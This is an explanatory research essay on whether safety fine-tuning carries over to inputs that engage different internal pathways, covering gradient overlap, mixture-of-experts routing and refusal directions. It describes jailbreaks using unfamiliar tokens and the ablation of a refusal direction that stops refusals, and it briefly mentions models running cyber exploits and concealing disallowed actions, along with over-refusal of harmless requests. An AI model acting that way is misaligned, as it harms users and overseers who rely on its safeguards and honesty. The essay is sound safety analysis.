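# Does safety fine-tuning transfer when deployment inputs use different internal pathways?

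## Safety fine-tuning and the parts of a model that process an input

Safety fine-tuning is further training of a language model, using examples, preferences or rewards, meant to make its behaviour safe. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A pretrained model can give dangerous medical advice or abuse its user, because learning to predict text does not make it harmless. Safety fine-tuning uses a limited set of inputs. The inputs a model receives in deployment are far more varied, and some activate different parts of the network than the fine-tuning inputs did. The question is whether good behaviour learned through one set of parts still appears when the model uses others.

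### From tokens to activations

Most large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a learned vector (list of numbers), and combines it with a code for the token's position. The result is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later part of the model adds something.

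Each layer adds to the stream twice. The attention heads go first. A head works out how much weight each earlier token should get, mixes information from those tokens in that proportion and adds the result to the current token's stream. This is how a pronoun late in a sentence can pick up the name it refers to. Then comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron; some papers say feed-forward layer), which handles each position by itself. Leaving out some normalisation steps, layer $\ell$ computes

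$$r'_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_{\ell,h}, \qquad r_\ell = r'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final token's stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. *Failure by Interference* (2025) gives the full equations for these steps. Because every update to the stream is an addition, any later component can use what an early head contributes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore describes the stream as a shared communication channel.

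Weights are the values a model learns in training, and they are the same for every input. Activations are the values the model computes for each input. Fine-tuning changes the weights. An internal pathway is the set of parts of the network that process a given input, and it is defined by activations.

### How developers fine-tune for safety

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with the responses they want and train the model further to predict those responses token by token. As in pretraining, the loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each correct next token, so it is larger when that probability is low. Jurafsky and Martin describe how Bianchi and colleagues (2024) built such a dataset for safety. The researchers took harmful questions, such as how to embezzle money, used a language model to paraphrase them and draft safe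 answers, and reviewed the answers by hand. Mixing 500 of these examples into a large general dataset made the resulting models substantially less harmful.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing two responses to the same prompt and marking the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the probability of people preferring response A to response B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice people made. The language model then generates responses to training prompts and is trained to increase their average score. Training also applies a penalty equal to $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much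 two probability distributions differ, between the model's outputs and those of the model it started from. Without this penalty, training on the small preference dataset would typically erase what the model learned in pretraining.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues (2023), uses the same comparisons without a reward model. In the optimal solution to the RLHF problem, the reward of a response equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, so DPO replaces the rewards with the log-ratios. Its loss is the negative logarithm of $\sigma$ applied to $\beta$ times the difference between the log-ratio of the preferred response and that of the rejected one. The loss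 falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model.

Each of these losses, including the penalty term in RLHF, is an average over the prompts in the training set. Any change in the model's behavior on other prompts is therefore a side effect of weight changes made to reduce the loss on the training prompts.

### What a pathway consists of

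Anyone who wants to say that two inputs use different pathways must first pick a unit to compare.

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. On each token it computes a number, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, promotes the token "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the gated MLPs of many current models, an activation can be positive or negative, and some researchers treat these two "poles" of a neuron separately.

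A direction is a vector in activation space, ignoring its length. A neuron's output vector gives one, but most directions don't correspond to any single neuron. The most important example for safety training is the refusal direction, which makes a model refuse a request when it is present in the activations.

A feature is a direction or unit that represents a recognisable concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats neurons and attention heads as coordinates of the architecture, and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. A claimed feature can therefore turn out to be a mistake. Researchers usually look for features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

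A circuit is a sparse subgraph of the model's computation that is responsible for a given behaviour. Its nodes are components, and its edges are the flow of information between them through the residual stream. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) uses whole attention heads and whole MLPs, but notes that one could also split an MLP into neurons or merge the heads of a layer.

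In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller MLPs, called experts, replace a single large one. A router, a small learned function, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The other experts compute nothing for that token. Some of these models also have a shared expert that processes every token. Models without experts are called dense.

### The dispute over neurons

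For several years most interpretability researchers avoided neurons. Anthropic (2023) judged that the neuron is the most natural unit of computation but not a natural unit for human understanding. Many neurons fire on inputs that seem unrelated. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If so, a shared neuron is little evidence that two inputs share any real processing, and you need features instead.

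In October 2026, Goodfire, an interpretability company, disputed that view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons extending their function to related inputs. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90 percent figure is uncertain, as Cammarata acknowledges, because it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing.

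A month later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported firmer numbers for a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations on each pass, the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. They also asked a judge model to predict, using only a written description of a neuron, whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.

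Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, studied what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a single fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, although those neurons were generally related to the fact. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version, using models that researchers had deliberately trained to have bad or hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had from pretraining. Safety training may well work in the same way, though these were not safety-trained models.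 If so, it would act largely by changing when existing parts fire and how strongly, and an input that never engages those parts could escape its effects.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) soon objected that Goodfire's sparsity figures all came from one model. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as models grow, but the number per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If two unrelated tokens each drew 21.5 percent of the largest model's neurons at random, they would still have about 61,000 in common. Real neurons don't fire at random, but a raw count of shared neurons means little unless it is compared with a chance level of this kind.

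The same post describes a problem specific to mixture-of-experts models. Expert neurons look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two models, sorting the tokens with ordinary k-means clustering made the neurons look almost as selective as sorting by the router did, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. A neuron-level difference between two inputs may therefore partly result from routing, and it shouldn't count as separate evidence from a difference in experts.

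Two inputs could also activate the same direction and still lead to different behaviour if one activates it more strongly. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector, which is a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and found that it steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, and their sum steered it towards an unrelated third. Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, though, and the directions a model ordinarily uses may not have them. Hewitt sees no reason to call the usual vectors more natural, but grants that some directions may be truly linear.

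In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that it is unknown whether the findings about neurons hold for the leading companies' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to carry over. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term programme of decomposing a model into interpretable components. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, it now puts more effort into nearer-term safety work and into describing models at different levels of abstraction.

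Researchers have not agreed on a unit for comparing pathways, and the choice affects whether two inputs count as using the same pathway. For example, a router may send two prompts to the same expert, where they activate different neurons. Their pathways are the same if compared by expert but barely overlap if compared by neuron.

### A chat model with tools

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible input. Here, the training distribution is the one the safety data comes from, and the deployment distribution is the one real use produces. An input is everything in the model's context when it responds: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, tool descriptions and the text that tools return. If the frequencies of inputs change between training and deployment but the right response to each input stays the same, statisticians call this covariate shift.

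Suppose a model's safety data consists of chat, as Anthropic's once largely did. When a user asks how to embezzle money, the model declines. A company then connects the model to its accounting software, with tools to read ledgers, send email and make transfers, and asks it to reconcile the quarter's accounts. This is an agentic setting, in which the model takes actions through tools over many steps. Forty steps in, the totals are slightly off, and a transfer between two clients' accounts would make them match. Nobody has asked a harmful question. The model should stop and report the discrepancy, but it isn't obvious that training on a few thousand chat refusals has taught it to. By this point, much of the text in its context also comes from its own earlier actions, so its behaviour partly determines its next inputs.

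The ledger is made up, but there are documented cases of serious misbehaviour by AI systems. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits by Claude and other models against real people and systems, and attempts by these models to cover up disallowed actions.

Do the inputs differ? The text alone settles that, and here they plainly do.

Researchers have to examine a model's activations to learn whether its internal computations differ between inputs, because the text alone doesn't show this. A request in French and its English translation share few tokens, yet a model might process both with mostly the same features. Ledgers and chat in English might share more or fewer features than their common language suggests.

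Measuring behaviour requires running the model and judging what it does. Separate circuits can both produce a refusal, and two inputs that use nearly the same parts can get opposite responses because the few parts they don't share decide the outcome. Showing that chat and agentic prompts activate different experts therefore doesn't establish that safety training fails on the agentic ones. That requires knowing how much a weight change made to improve the response to one input alters the response to another.

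## How training on one input changes the output on another

Let $f(x)$ be a single number summarising a model's response to an input $x$. For safety, $f(x)$ can be the score for refusing minus the score for complying, so a positive value means the model is more likely to refuse. The same weights $\theta$ process every input, so a training step on $x$ can also change $f$ at another input $x'$. How much $f(x')$ changes depends on the gradients of $f$ with respect to $\theta$ at the two inputs, so we can use these gradients to define pathway overlap exactly.

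### One gradient step

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ has one entry for each weight: the rate at which $f(x)$ rises as that weight increases. A weight with no influence on the output for $x$ has an entry of zero. If the training loss on $x$ is $L(f(x))$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, L'(f(x))\, \nabla f(x).$$

For a small step, the output at $x'$ changes by the inner product of the gradient there with this weight change:

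$$\Delta f(x') = \nabla f(x')\cdot\Delta\theta + O(\eta^2) = -\eta\, L'(f(x))\;\nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla f(x) + O(\eta^2).$$

The remainder $O(\eta^2)$ shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The inner product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results, so a weight contributes only if it affects both outputs. As a function of the two inputs, the inner product is the neural tangent kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to describe how neural networks change during training.

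Setting $x'=x$ in the same formula gives the change at the training input. The ratio of the two changes is the pathway overlap:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(x\to x') = \frac{\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

An overlap of 0.6 means that when training on $x$ changes the output there by a small amount, the output at $x'$ changes by 60 percent as much. The learning rate, the loss and any extra weight on the training example cancel out because they scale both changes equally. If the overlap is negative, training on $x$ moves the output at $x'$ in the opposite direction. The overlap can also exceed 1, and the overlap from $x$ to $x'$ can differ from the overlap from $x'$ to $x$. Dividing by the lengths of both gradients instead gives a correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1.

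This ratio comes from *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* by Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021). They trained a network to align building outlines with satellite images, using outlines that were themselves misplaced. After three rounds of training and realigning, the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5, far better than the labels the network had learned from. They explain that similar images share updates, so the errors in their labels average out.

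A language model's output is a vector with a score for every token, and the kernel becomes a matrix with an entry for each pair of tokens. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, writes the effect of one step on the log-probabilities at $x'$ as a product of three factors:

$$\Delta\log p(x') = -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y) + O(\eta^2).$$

$\mathcal{K}$ is the kernel. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the probabilities the model predicts for $x$ and the target $y$, which puts probability 1 on the correct token. $\mathcal{A}$ subtracts an average from the score changes, because probabilities must still sum to one. If the model already gives the safe response to a training prompt with near certainty, $\mathcal{G}$ is close to zero, and training on that prompt changes almost nothing on it or any other prompt. Adding more copies of refusals the model already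 gives reliably therefore has little effect on its behavior in deployment, even when the overlap is high.

Ren illustrates the formula with handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 made the network more likely to answer "4" for that image. It also made "4" more likely for an image of a 9, which looks similar, and left the answer for a 0 almost unchanged.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied the same analysis to language models. They suggest that it explains some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the training response to another. Long responses complicate the formula, because the input for each token includes the response so far. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies models that refuse harmless requests, therefore applies the formula only to the first token of the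 response. Such over-refusal is also a kind of transfer, because a training step that teaches a model to refuse one input pushes it toward refusing every overlapping input, including harmless ones.

### A linear layer

The simplest case is a single linear unit, $f = w\cdot a$, where $a$ is the vector of input activations and $w$ is the vector of weights. The gradient with respect to $w$ is $a$, so the inner product of two inputs' gradients equals the inner product of their activations.

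Suppose the training input has activations $(1,0)$, and a training step raises its output by 1 by changing the weights by $(1,0)$. A deployment input has activations $(0.6,0.8)$, a vector that also has length 1. Its output rises by $0.6\times1+0.8\times0=0.6$, which is 60 percent of the change on the training input. The output for an input with activations $(0,1)$ doesn't change, because the only weight that changed is multiplied by zero.

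Inside a deeper network, the effect of a layer on the final output also depends on what comes after it. Let $\delta$ be the vector of rates at which $f$ changes with each of the layer's outputs. The gradient for the layer's weight matrix is then the outer product $\delta a^\top$, and the inner product for two inputs factorises:

$$\langle \delta a^\top, \delta' a'^\top\rangle = (a\cdot a')(\delta\cdot\delta').$$

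When two inputs have identical activations in a layer, updating that layer's weights on one input can still leave the output on the other unchanged, if later layers use the layer's output in unrelated ways. If later layers use it in opposite ways, the update pushes the two outputs in opposite directions. Comparing activations alone can therefore mislead, although it takes much less compute than calculating gradients.

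A transformer applies the same matrix at every token position, so the matrix's gradient is the sum of the gradients from each position, as Charpiat and colleagues show for networks that reuse weights. For two texts, the expression above therefore becomes a sum over every pair of positions, one from each text. The gradients for a long ledger and a short chat message could overlap through a handful of tokens, although the ledger has so many positions that their contributions may also cancel.

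Counting shared parts gives the right answer in one setting. In a network of rectified linear units, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and a path from input to output is active when every unit along it is on. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) introduced a count of the paths that are active for both of two inputs. *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2021) restates the main result, that in an infinitely wide network with suitable random weights and fixed on/off states, the neural tangent kernel is proportional to this count times the inner product of the inputs. The count multiplies across layers, so two inputs that share half of their active units in each of three layers share only one active path in eight. This steep decline needn't occur in a transformer, because the residual stream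 lets information bypass any layer, which adds many shorter paths.

### Two experts

A mixture-of-experts layer adds a weighted sum of expert outputs, $\sum_i g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$, to the residual stream. The gate $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives to expert $i$. It also multiplies the gradient for that expert's weights, so an expert with a small gate contributes little to the output and learns little from the input.

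Take two experts that are identical except for their gates and receive the same activations from both inputs. The router gives the training input gates of 0.9 and 0.1, and the deployment input gates of 0.1 and 0.9. Apart from a common factor, the inner product of the training gradient with the deployment gradient is

$$0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18,$$

while that of the training gradient with itself is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. The overlap is $0.18/0.82$, or about 22 percent. The router's own weights add nothing here: the two experts compute the same thing and the gates sum to 1, so shifting weight from one to the other leaves the output as it was. If the router sent each input to a single expert, a different one for each, the overlap through the experts would be zero.

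That is the overlap within the expert layer only. Embeddings, attention heads, the router and any shared expert also process both inputs, and every part that training changes contributes to the total:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(x\to x')=\sum_p s_p\,o_p.$$

In this sum, $s_p$ is the share of the squared gradient length at $x$ that comes from part $p$, and $o_p$ is the overlap within that part alone. If the inputs go to entirely different experts, but the shared layers account for half of the squared gradient length and have an overlap of 0.6, then 30 percent of the change still carries over to the other input.

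Shared layers can also affect an expert that never saw the training data. Vankadara, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, split the change in a layer's output into two terms,

$$\Delta h=\Delta W\,a+W_0\,\Delta a,$$

where $W_0$ is the initial weight matrix. $\Delta W\,a$ comes from the layer's own update, and $W_0\,\Delta a$ from updates to earlier layers, which change the activations coming in. An untrained expert has $\Delta W=0$, but $\Delta a$ can still alter what it computes. How large that effect is may depend on scale. When they trained small image classifiers from scratch under a widely used scaling scheme, the term from earlier layers shrank as the networks grew wider and gained experts, and it was still shrinking with scale after 1,000 updates. They proposed a different scheme that prevents this.

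### The mismatch argument

Safety datasets are mostly in English, although the models handle other languages, as Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, point out. Gaps like this one suggest an argument that safety training won't carry over to some of the inputs where it is needed:

1. Training on one input changes the response to another only through parts that are active for both.
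2. Safety data and the riskiest deployment inputs have few active parts in common.
3. Therefore safe behaviour learned from the safety data does not appear on those deployment inputs.

For one small step of plain gradient descent, it follows from the algebra that training on one input changes the output on another only through parts of the network active on both, provided a "part" is a single weight and "active" means that changing the weight would change the output. The claim is false if only experts count as parts, because two inputs with no expert in common still share every attention layer. It can also fail for a neuron or feature that fires on both inputs, since its contribution may be zero or negative, depending on what later layers do with it.

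The overlap in active parts between safety data and deployment inputs has to be measured, with each part weighted by its share of the squared gradient length, as in the sum above. Counting the shared parts is the wrong measure because two inputs might share thousands of neurons that hardly affect refusal, or a single attention head that carries most of the training signal.

Theory also gives some reason to expect more sharing than the argument assumes. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses simplified networks in which gates open and close separate pathways. It describes learning as a race between pathways, with a built-in bias towards representations that several tasks share. A plausible reason is that a pathway serving many inputs gets updates from all of them and so learns faster. However, each pathway in these networks is linear, so the result is only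 suggestive for language models.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless we also know how the model behaved before training and how large the change was. Suppose training raises the refusal score by 10 at the training input and, with an overlap of 22 percent, by 2.2 at a deployment input. If the model is choosing only between refusing and complying, its probability of refusing is the logistic function of the score. A deployment input that started at −1, where the chance of refusal is 27 percent, ends at 1.2, where it is 77 percent. With the same increase, one that started at −5 ends at −2.8, and the model still complies about 94 percent of the time. If the model already behaved safely on an input before fine-tuning, no transfer is needed there.

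### Hard cases for the argument

Suppose two experts perform exactly the same function but have separate weights. The router sends requests in chat to one and requests contained in a company's accounts to the other. If fine-tuning trains the chat expert to turn a request for theft into a refusal, the accounts expert's weights don't change, so it still performs the original function.

Now suppose that both experts write the same vector, representing "this is theft", to the residual stream, and that a later attention head reads it. Fine-tuning can teach the head to respond to that vector with a refusal. Because both inputs give the head the same vector, all of the change in its weights carries over from one input to the other. If the head and the chat expert each account for half of the squared gradient length, the overlap is 50 percent. It is 100 percent if developers train only the head,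 and zero if they train only the experts. The routes through the model are the same in all three cases, so a difference in routing is little help in predicting transfer unless one also knows where in the model the safety training made its changes.

Jain and colleagues also found experimentally that safety training can fail to transfer between inputs with the same function. They trained small dense transformers on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with an object. Only the combination can make an input unsafe. For example, "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". They left some task tokens out of the safety data, but for each one the data included another token that performed exactly the same operation. They used the omitted tokens to imitate jailbreaks that rely on an unfamiliar language or format. Across the kinds of jailbreak they studied, the activations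 resembled those of safe inputs, and the model processed the requests as if they were safe. So the parts of the network that would have triggered a refusal didn't respond to the omitted tokens as they did to the equivalent tokens in the safety data.

Two inputs can also take the same route but call for different behaviour. A question about killing a computer process and one about killing a person might go through the same experts with similar activations, say $(1,0.1)$ for the harmful question and $(1,-0.1)$ for the harmless one. Their overlap is $0.99/1.01$, or 98 percent, so a training step that pushes the model to refuse the harmful question pushes it almost as strongly to refuse the harmless one.

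Yet a single linear unit can separate them. Training it on both questions with opposite targets leads to exactly the weights $(0,10)$, which give outputs of 1 and −1. The output then depends only on the small difference between the questions' activations, and the large shared activation has no effect. A new harmful request with activations $(1,0)$ therefore gets an output of 0, halfway between refusing and complying, even though it had a 99 percent overlap with the harmful training example when training began. Charpiat and colleagues prove that two inputs with a gradient correlation of exactly 1 must get the same output, at least in ordinary networks that don't reuse weights, but the two questions here have a correlation of 0.98 and can get opposite outputs.

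How training changes the output on a new input depends on that input's overlap with all the training examples together, including those that push the output the other way. High overlap therefore doesn't guarantee transfer, and separate experts don't rule it out.

### Where the first-order picture fails

Fine-tuning takes many steps, and the overlaps from single steps do not simply add up. If the earlier linear unit starts with weights at zero and is trained until its output on $(0.6,0.8)$ is 1, its weights end at $(0.6,0.8)$ and its output on $(0,1)$ is 0.8. If the training data also includes $(1,0)$ with a target of 1, the weights end at $(1,0.5)$ and the output on $(0,1)$ is only 0.5. The added example has no overlap with $(0,1)$, but it raises the first weight, which then produces most of the output on both training examples and leaves less for the second weight to learn.

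In a linear model, one can calculate the result exactly from the kernel, but in a finite network the kernel changes during training because the gradients change as the weights move. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinite width. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. The bound grows with training time. A penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights tightens it, but too strong a penalty can keep the model from learning the task.

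The best direct test on language models is rather old and small. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in masked words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They checked whether a linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and whether the kernel changed little. Both conditions held consistently on eight of the tasks. The approximation worked better when the prompt made the task resemble pretraining, such as filling in "great" or "terrible" after a review. Learning to refuse in chat might resemble these tasks, since Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning mostly reuses functions the neurons already have, but long training on agentic tasks could well change the model more.

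For many purposes, it may be enough for the ranking of influences between inputs to stay stable, even if their sizes change. In Ren's digit experiment, the size of the kernel changed considerably during training, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed fairly stable after about 30 epochs (passes through the data). *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland found relative influence roughly stable in language-model fine-tuning too. If so, researchers could use overlaps computed before safety training to predict which deployment inputs will benefit most, though not by how much.

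Training can also change which parts of a network are active. In an image-classification experiment, Lakshminarayanan and Singh separated learning which units switch on from learning the remaining weights. Accuracy was 67 percent with a fixed random on/off pattern and nearly 80 percent with a fixed pattern taken from a trained network, close to the 80.3 percent of an ordinary network. A pretrained language model already has a learned pattern, so treating that pattern as fixed is a more reasonable approximation for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. In a mixture-of-experts model, though, a tiny change to the router can send an input to different experts, and the gradient for the old experts doesn't predict the resulting jump in the output.

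The examples so far assume plain gradient descent, but developers commonly train language models with Adam, which rescales the update for each weight. Malladi and colleagues explain that early in training, Adam acts roughly as if it used only the sign of each gradient entry. In the example with two experts, the gradient for the second expert is nine times smaller than for the first but has the same signs. A sign-based step on the training input alone would therefore change both experts equally, and the overlap would be 100 percent instead of 22. If the router sends the training input only to the first expert, the second has a gradient of exactly zero and still learns nothing from it. Under Adam, whether an expert receives any of the safety data can therefore matter more than how large its gate is. The effect is less clear-cut in practice because real batches mix many inputs and, later in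 training, Adam's updates also depend on past gradients.

Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adapters, freezing each original matrix $W$ and adding to it the product of two thin trainable matrices. One thin matrix starts at random values and the other at zero, so at the first step the adapter's gradient is a random projection of the full gradient. Random projections into enough dimensions roughly preserve inner products, and Malladi and colleagues use this to prove that adapters of sufficient rank leave the kernel nearly unchanged, with high probability. They consider the result meaningful only where the linear approximation already holds and only for plain gradient descent. The result also compares an adapter with full training of the same matrices. If developers attach adapters to the attention layers alone, the experts no longer contribute to the sum over parts, and the gradients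 of two inputs that go to different experts may overlap more than they would under full fine-tuning.

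## What safety fine-tuning changes inside dense models

How far safety training carries over depends on which weights it changes and which inputs those weights affect. Dense models are the simplest case because they have no router, but the evidence from them is mixed. In a tiny model trained on an artificial language, safety training made a narrow change that failed on unfamiliar inputs. In full-sized chat models, however, researchers have found mechanisms for refusing and for producing harmful text that are shared across many languages and many kinds of harm.

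### A selective change in a small model

The artificial language comes from the 2024 study by Jain and colleagues, whose transformers had only six layers and about three million parameters. Each input has two task tokens and 15 to 25 text tokens. Each task token represents a substitution that swaps every vocabulary item for another, and the model must apply both substitutions to the text. The text comes from a grammar that expands symbols at random until only tokens remain. Some of these symbols represent mostly safe subject matter, for which eight of ten tasks are safe, while others represent mostly unsafe subject matter, for which only two are safe. When the tasks and text make an unsafe combination, the model should output a "null" token, which represents a refusal. The researchers trained this behavior with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which lowers the loss on the wanted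 response while raising it on the unwanted one.

To find out whether the model came to separate safe from unsafe inputs internally, they averaged a layer's MLP activations over each group, giving the vectors $\mu_S$ and $\mu_U$. For an input with activations $a$, they computed

$$\tau = \|a-\mu_U\| - \|a-\mu_S\|,$$

which is positive when the input lies closer to the safe average. After safety training, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning pushed the clusters further apart than supervised fine-tuning did.

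They then examined the weight change behind this, $\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$, in the first matrix of an MLP. The main output directions of $\Delta W$ lay mostly outside the old matrix's column space, which is the set of outputs it can produce, so the change added something to the activations that the old weights could not have produced. This alone is weak evidence, because the matrix turns 192 numbers into 768. Its column space therefore fills at most a quarter of the available dimensions, and a random direction would also lie mostly outside it. The comparison with ordinary instruction training is stronger evidence, because its weight change stayed much closer to the old column space.

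Jain and colleagues found that the weight change $\Delta W$ acts mainly on unsafe inputs. If $\Delta W$ were a single outer product $uv^\top$, it would add $(v\cdot a)\,u$ to the layer's output, where $a$ is the input's activation vector. It would have no effect on inputs whose activations are perpendicular to $v$. A real $\Delta W$ is a sum of such terms, each with an input direction $v_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$, so they measured $\sigma_i\, v_i\cdot a$ for activations scaled to length 1. The values were large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones.

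Safety training also concentrated the unsafe cluster's variance along one direction. After DPO, that direction accounted for about 62 percent of the total variance in unsafe activations, while the top direction for safe activations accounted for 12 percent. These shares are the top singular value of each cluster's covariance matrix divided by the sum of its singular values (the nuclear norm).

These are all descriptions of geometry. Jain and colleagues also ran a causal test, in which they set the weights to $W_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\Delta W$ and varied $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 changed the model's behaviour on unsafe inputs and left the rest alone, as we would expect if the change serves only to pick out unsafe inputs and refuse them. Going beyond 1 made the model from supervised fine-tuning, the weakest of the three methods, harder to jailbreak without making it worse on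 safe inputs.

The Llama checks are less conclusive. The researchers wrote 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts in plain English, each pairing a task with an object, and compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions. Activations for safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters only in the chat models. In Llama-2, the weight change again lay largely outside the column space of the original weights, and activations shifted more for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. But Meta never released a Llama-2 with instruction training alone, so the difference between the base and chat versions also includes the effects of instruction training.

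The most important test of transfer used two of the twelve task tokens, which the researchers left out of the safety data while including their exact equivalents. After DPO at the larger of two learning rates, the model gave the null token for 99.6 percent of ordinary unsafe inputs. But when an unsafe input included a left-out token as one of its two task tokens, the model carried out the instruction with 96.1 percent accuracy. That accuracy was 98.5 percent after unlearning and 100 percent after supervised fine-tuning. $\Delta W$ hardly responded to these inputs, even though the model had learned before safety training that each left-out token does the same thing as its equivalent.

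How far this result applies to real models depends on what they learned before safety training. Nothing in the artificial language marks a combination as harmful until the safety data does, so fine-tuning had to build a detector from whatever differences happened to separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones. A chat model has already been trained on text about fraud and violence in many languages. If it already has a feature for harmful intent, safety training can attach refusal to that feature, and the model will then refuse a request in unfamiliar wording as long as the request activates the feature.

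### The refusal direction across languages

Some evidence for a common refusal mechanism came in the same year from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took a model's average activations on harmful prompts, at one layer and token position, and subtracted its average activations on harmless ones:

$$r = \bar a_{\text{harmful}} - \bar a_{\text{harmless}}.$$

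Researchers tested chat models that refused nearly all harmful requests. When they removed the component along a single direction $r$ from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing, and adding $r$ made the models refuse harmless requests too. The researchers concluded that this direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Later work still attributes refusal to directions inside the model, but to more than one. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in multilingual models, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness, at the tokens of the user's instruction, and a different one for refusal, at the tokens that follow it. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares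 eleven kinds of refusal, some of which are unrelated to safety, such as declining a task the model cannot do. Each kind has its own direction, but steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, apparently because the directions share a core set of features, alongside others that affect the style of the refusal.

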